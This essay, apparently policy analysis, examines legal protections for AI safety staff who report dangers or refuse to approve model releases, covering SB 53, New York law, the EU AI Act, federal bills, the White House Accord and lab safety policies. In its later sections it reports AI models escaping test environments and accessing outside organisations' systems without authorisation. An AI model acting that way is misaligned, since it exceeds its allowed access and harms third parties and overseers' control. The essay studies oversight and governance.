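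New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. It has no whistleblower section, so employees rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry. Section 740 protects employees and independent contractors who object to, or refuse to take part in, an activity they reasonably believe is unlawful or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer who refuses to approve a dangerous but lawful release could therefore have a claim at a developer's New York office but not at its San Francisco office.

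The EU's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The whistleblowing directive now protects people who report breaches of the act. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed and Meta has not, helps developers show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, developers should assign responsibility for the most serious risks at every level of the company and give the people responsible adequate resources. They should also not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about such risks, and the chapter counts a negative evaluation as retaliation. But the code lets the company decide whether to proceed and gives no individual a veto.

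Congress has two main proposals. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to committee on 15 May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger, even if the employer has broken no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical wording as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026.

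The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not protect a refusal, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in their paper of the same name. They propose covering anyone who disobeys an instruction they reasonably believe would require breaking a federal law or a state AI law. That would help, but it would leave out a safety officer who refuses because a lawful release looks dangerous, which is probably the more common case. Gitau and colleagues also object to wording that protects a report of danger only if the employer failed to "appropriately respond" to it. An employer could hold one meeting about the danger and argue that it had responded.

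The second proposal is the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Its whistleblower section may indirectly protect some refusals. It covers "protected conduct" under a law for federal employees, and that law protects refusing an order that would require breaking the law. A court would have to decide whether wording meant for civil servants applies at a private company, so a drafter who wants to protect refusals should do so explicitly. The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which could include SB 53. A stand-alone House bill with the draft's audits and transparency reports followed in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

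| Law or proposal | Status | Reports covered | Refusals covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and the general Labor Code | In force | Violations of law; catastrophic risks, for some employees | Only if taking part would break a law |
| New York: Labor Law section 740 | In force | Violations of law and substantial dangers to the public | Yes, on a reasonable belief in either |
| EU: AI Act and whistleblowing directive | In force | Breaches of the act | Not expressly |
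| US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in committee | Federal violations and substantial dangers | No |
| US: Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Federal violations, and perhaps dangers | Perhaps, through a cross-reference |

### Reporting and refusing under SB 53

Suppose a developer in San Francisco asks a biosecurity specialist on Friday to sign a statement that a model's safeguards are good enough for release on Monday. The specialist refuses because half of the planned tests have not been run. On Tuesday the developer dismisses the specialist for being "difficult to work with".

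SB 53 forbids retaliation for disclosing information, and refusing to sign a form discloses very little. A written explanation to a manager can count as a disclosure, so the two-line note that helps an aviation inspector would help here too. It probably doesn't matter that the manager already knew about the missing tests. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that the state's general whistleblower law protects a report even if the recipient already knows about the violation, and a court might well read SB 53 the same way.

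The content of the note matters more. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

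A separate provision of California's Labor Code, section 1102.5(c), protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a state appeals court held that the employee must show that the activity would actually have broken the law. An employee who reports a violation needs only reasonable cause to believe it occurred. So if a specialist reasonably but wrongly suspects a violation, California protects them for reporting it but may not protect them for refusing to sign off.

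| What the specialist does | Likely position in California |
|---|---|
| Leaves the form unsigned and says nothing | Probably no protection |
| Writes that the release would breach the company's published framework | The report is protected; the refusal is too if the release really would breach it |
| Writes that the model could help someone make a biological weapon capable of killing hundreds | The report is protected if the specialist has reasonable cause and the right kind of job |
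| Writes that the tests are too incomplete to tell | Doubtful, unless the framework required the tests |
| Writes that the model gives individual users dangerous medical advice | Outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk |

The second row makes the developer's own framework unusually important. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with what they publish, so if the framework promises certain tests before release, a specialist who refuses to sign off without them can be refusing to break the law. A vague framework protects fewer refusals. Management could also use the familiar tactic of redefining the task, by removing the awkward test from the framework and asking for the signature again, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

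SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees whose job concerns those risks. An employer would therefore struggle to argue, as the Texas nuclear inspector's employer did, that the specialist was only doing their job.

### Who is left out, and what a claim is worth

The law calls these people "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this definition could include anyone who works on information security or only the few people on a catastrophic-risk team, and that a court may have to decide. An engineer who is not a covered employee but notices the same danger can safely report a violation of law, but not a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

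Neither California law protects contractors, although developers often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Researchers at outside evaluation organisations are also unprotected. The federal bill would cover contractors but not these researchers, who may not personally have a contract with the developer. If a researcher reports that a developer has concealed bad test results, the developer can end that researcher's access to its models. Steve English's offshore case also depended partly on who counted as the employer.

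An employee may not know whether SB 53 applies to their employer. As of 26 January 2026, LawAI knew of only two developers, xAI and OpenAI, that had publicly crossed the computing threshold. Others have probably crossed it since, and Anthropic has published a compliance framework under the law. But the act does not require developers to disclose how much computing power they used, so an employee at a smaller company might have to guess.

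SB 53 gives the people it covers the same favourable rules of proof as American aviation and nuclear law, including the contributing-factor test. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues. In the example, the specialist's colleagues might testify that "difficult" referred to the refusal, but the specialist would still need the note to prove that there was a report.

The official penalty is small. California can fine a developer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes.

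Shares complicate the remedy because they can make up much of an AI researcher's pay. Both federal proposals would award double back pay, but Gitau and colleagues note that the case law on shares not yet earned is unsettled. Suppose an officer is dismissed a year before $2 million in shares vest and loses those shares and a year's salary of $300,000, for a total of $2.3 million. If back pay covers only salary, doubling it gives $600,000, so the officer could win and still be $1.7 million worse off. A claim should therefore expressly include the lost shares.

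The House draft gives an employee up to six years to sue in federal court, but the employee must first complain to the Labor Department and wait 180 days. Complaints follow the rules in AIR21, the aviation law, which allow only 90 days to file. An officer who noticed only the six-year limit could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the claim.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

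1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company acts on them.

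*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal obligation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines the companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The companies have set no deadline for the auditor to finish any work.

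The accord is most useful for the reporting line, because a head of safety could report to the board committee. However, the four layers do not include control over that person's pay or removal. The accord also gives the internal team a duty to check but no power to stop anything. If the team finds a failed control the day before a release, it can report the failure, but the release can still go ahead.

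A company could go further by stating in its minimum standards that a written objection from the head of the internal team suspends a release until the board committee answers it in writing. The auditor could then list every objection and what happened next. This would take a few paragraphs in an internal document and need no new law, but the company could delete them whenever it liked.

### Safety posts and reviews inside the companies

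Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff first reviews a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The group makes recommendations to the chief executive or their designee, who then decides. A safety committee of the board oversees those decisions and has the authority to delay a release. In the terms used for the other industries, a member of the advisory group who objects has a right to advise.

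The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low. When a model reaches certain capability levels, an "appropriate" governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The framework names no individual who must agree. Deciding as a group can make pressure on any one person less effective, but it can also hide the fact that someone disagreed, as it can in an American drug company's quality control unit.

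Anthropic has the most clearly designated post. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to maintaining a Responsible Scaling Officer and a process for staff to report possible breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. Under the 2025 text, the officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions, oversaw the policy and told the board about serious non-compliance. The chief executive and the officer together made the final decision on whether a model's capabilities and safeguards met the policy's requirements.

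Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, the company publishes risk reports explaining why it considers it acceptable to proceed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that these reports assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's model adds to what already exists. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of the directors, must also approve it.

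The table follows the officer through the steps, using the duties in the 2025 text and the approval rule added in 2026.

| Step | What the policy or the law provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | The officer and the chief executive approve training and deployment decisions | Written, but shared |
| Override | The board and the Trust must approve some decisions; no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive | Partly written, otherwise discretionary |
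| Reporting line | The officer can go to the board about serious non-compliance; the company decides the officer's pay and appraisal | Access written; pay and appraisal discretionary |
| Ban on pressure | A promise to protect staff who report non-compliance, but no rule against pressing the officer to approve | Absent for the officer |
| Line to the regulator | California law permits reports of some dangers; nobody has to report a refusal or an override | Permission written in law; duty absent |
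| Removal | No required grounds, notice to a regulator or outside consent | Absent |
| Claim | California law covers reports and a narrow class of refusals | Written in law |

The officer's strongest protection may be personal standing. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can refuse a chief executive with less fear than a new manager could. But a chief science officer also wants the company's research to succeed, and a founder's wealth depends on the company's value. Those interests would be hard to reconcile with nuclear law's requirement of independence from cost and schedule. The protection might also disappear when someone less powerful takes the post.

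The officer's duties can also change quickly. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, is the fourth numbered revision since February. Anthropic writes on its page about the policy that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes every few months, but it means that the standard that justified an officer's refusal in June may not be in the policy in July. A company could keep revising its policy but apply the old text to any model already under review, unless the officer agrees to the change.

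The current policy also provides for external review of the risk reports, which offers an easy way to test how well the officer's post works. The reviewer could ask the officer privately whether anyone had pressed for an approval, and could publish the number of refusals and overrides even if the details stayed confidential.

### What the marginal-risk test does to a refusal

Suppose five developers already sell models that could each help an attacker in the same way. A sixth can truthfully say that its model adds little danger, and each of the other five can say the same about its next release. An officer who has to judge only the added danger will find fewer reasons to refuse as the industry becomes more dangerous.

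An officer should sign a statement about the model's own risk and leave the comparison with rivals to the board, which would have to sign the decision to proceed. A QP likewise cannot certify a contaminated batch of medicine because a competitor is selling something worse. There is still a serious argument for considering rivals, because if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the public may face the same danger with less research into reducing it. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

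### Departures and authority in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies the allegation. The timing is suspicious but does not establish which account is true.

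The case is more useful for examining authority than motive. The published account describes her objection but mentions no required approval that she withheld. OpenAI could therefore go ahead without formally overruling anyone, and a tribunal would have no refusal or override to examine. SB 53 would probably not have helped her either unless she had reported a violation of law, because harm to individual children does not normally meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

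In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over fears about losing control of AI. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites Semafor's reporting that the resignation was a major reason for talks among three senators on a bipartisan AI safety bill. A resignation can reach Congress faster than most internal objections. But the person who resigns leaves the disputed decision to the people who remain, and can no longer see what they decide.

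Later that month, as Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". If the report is right, staff recognised the danger and told the right people, which did not happen with the pressure test on Deepwater Horizon. A rule requiring executives to answer the warnings in writing before continuing would have directly addressed the failure the report describes.

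Money can also affect what departing staff say. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. AI safety staff can often find another job more easily than a nuclear inspector can, so they may fear losing their shares more than unemployment. Employees on work visas can also have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, and the federal bill would not expressly stop an employer from threatening them with this.

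### A statutory safety officer

Some proposals already outline a legal safety post. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for following their safety plans. The Great American AI Act draft would require licensed auditors to assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior personnel responsible for compliance. The draft does not define empowerment, so an auditor might accept a title and a seat in meetings as sufficient.

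A fuller law could require every large developer to give a regulator the names of a safety officer and a deputy, and to get the officer's signature before a model passes certain points in its development. The other protections would then apply to a definite act, the officer's refusal to sign. Each part of this design faces objections.

A QP certifies a batch against a registered specification, but there is no agreed standard for how safe an AI model must be. Two competent people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model could help a terrorist. If the law required officers to certify that a model was "safe", whether they signed would depend on how cautious or obliging they were, whatever the test results.

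The House draft shows how hard it is to write a general standard. Under the draft, risk reduction is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An officer would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of an epidemic, and could defend almost any answer. This is a political judgement that the officer has no special qualification to make.

The officer could instead certify facts, such as that the company ran every test its framework requires on the version it plans to release, that named safeguards passed, and that the form lists every unresolved objection from the testing staff. An outsider can check who is right in most disputes over these statements. A developer could still choose easy tests, so the law would need a minimum list of tests and an auditor to review it. The officer would need a separate right to refuse, with written reasons,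 because of a danger that no test covers.

Another difficulty is that no US agency licenses AI models or safety officers. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports, but LawAI finds that the office lacks clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The state's attorney general can receive a report of catastrophic risk but has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. The expert panel on Boeing found that experienced employees were leaving the FAA, and a new AI agency would have to compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world.

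That is a good reason not to copy the QP's licence yet, but a regulator can receive documents without licensing anyone. The law could require the developer to send the regulator any refusal, with the company's answer, before going ahead, much as British nuclear operators must report advice they mean to reject. The House draft would also create licensed auditors with access to a developer's staff and records. An auditor could rule on a disputed fact within a few days, provided the developer could not replace the auditor after an unwelcome ruling. The European Commission already has enforcement powers and could receive the same documents.

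The timing of the decision is a harder problem. An aircraft is delivered once, but a developer may train a model for months, test it, let its own staff use it, and release it in stages, so a veto over the final release can come too late. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents all happened during testing, before any release that an officer could have refused.

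The House draft's definition of "deploy" would be a poor trigger for the officer's veto, because it covers making a model available to a third party but excludes access for development or assessment. The officer should instead sign off separately before a very large training run, any test with internet access, wide use by the company's own staff, and outside release. The officer would also need the power to stop work between those points, as a radiation safety officer can.

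Pausing a training run can be expensive. If a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a day's pause costs $4.8 million. But the developer can save the model's state and resume later, and can often use the chips for something else during the pause. A pause in training is therefore usually easier to reverse than a rushed release. This is especially true if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because it cannot recall copies others have downloaded.

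Developers can also object that one person should not be able to hold up a product that millions of people use. The officer might be wrong, want attention, or believe that nobody should build such models. A developer with only one such post would also be tempted to appoint someone compliant, as a manufacturer with a sole QP is.

The independent board committee in the White House Accord could have five working days to uphold or override the officer's refusal by a recorded vote, with written reasons and a copy to the regulator. The refusal would stand until the committee voted, and an officer who saw an immediate danger could stop a run before putting anything in writing. Directors may want the release as much as the chief executive does, but a director who votes to override a specific warning can expect to answer for it if the warning proves right.

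The override would make strong protection against removal easier to justify, because a company that can lawfully overrule a mistaken refusal has less need to dismiss the person who made it. For a year after a refusal, the law could therefore require the developer to get an outside body's approval before dismissing or transferring the officer, and let the officer's shares continue to vest while that body decides. Germany protects some radiation officers for a year after they lose the post, although they often have less power than this officer would. The developer could still remove the officer for incompetence or misconduct, but it would have to produce evidence first.
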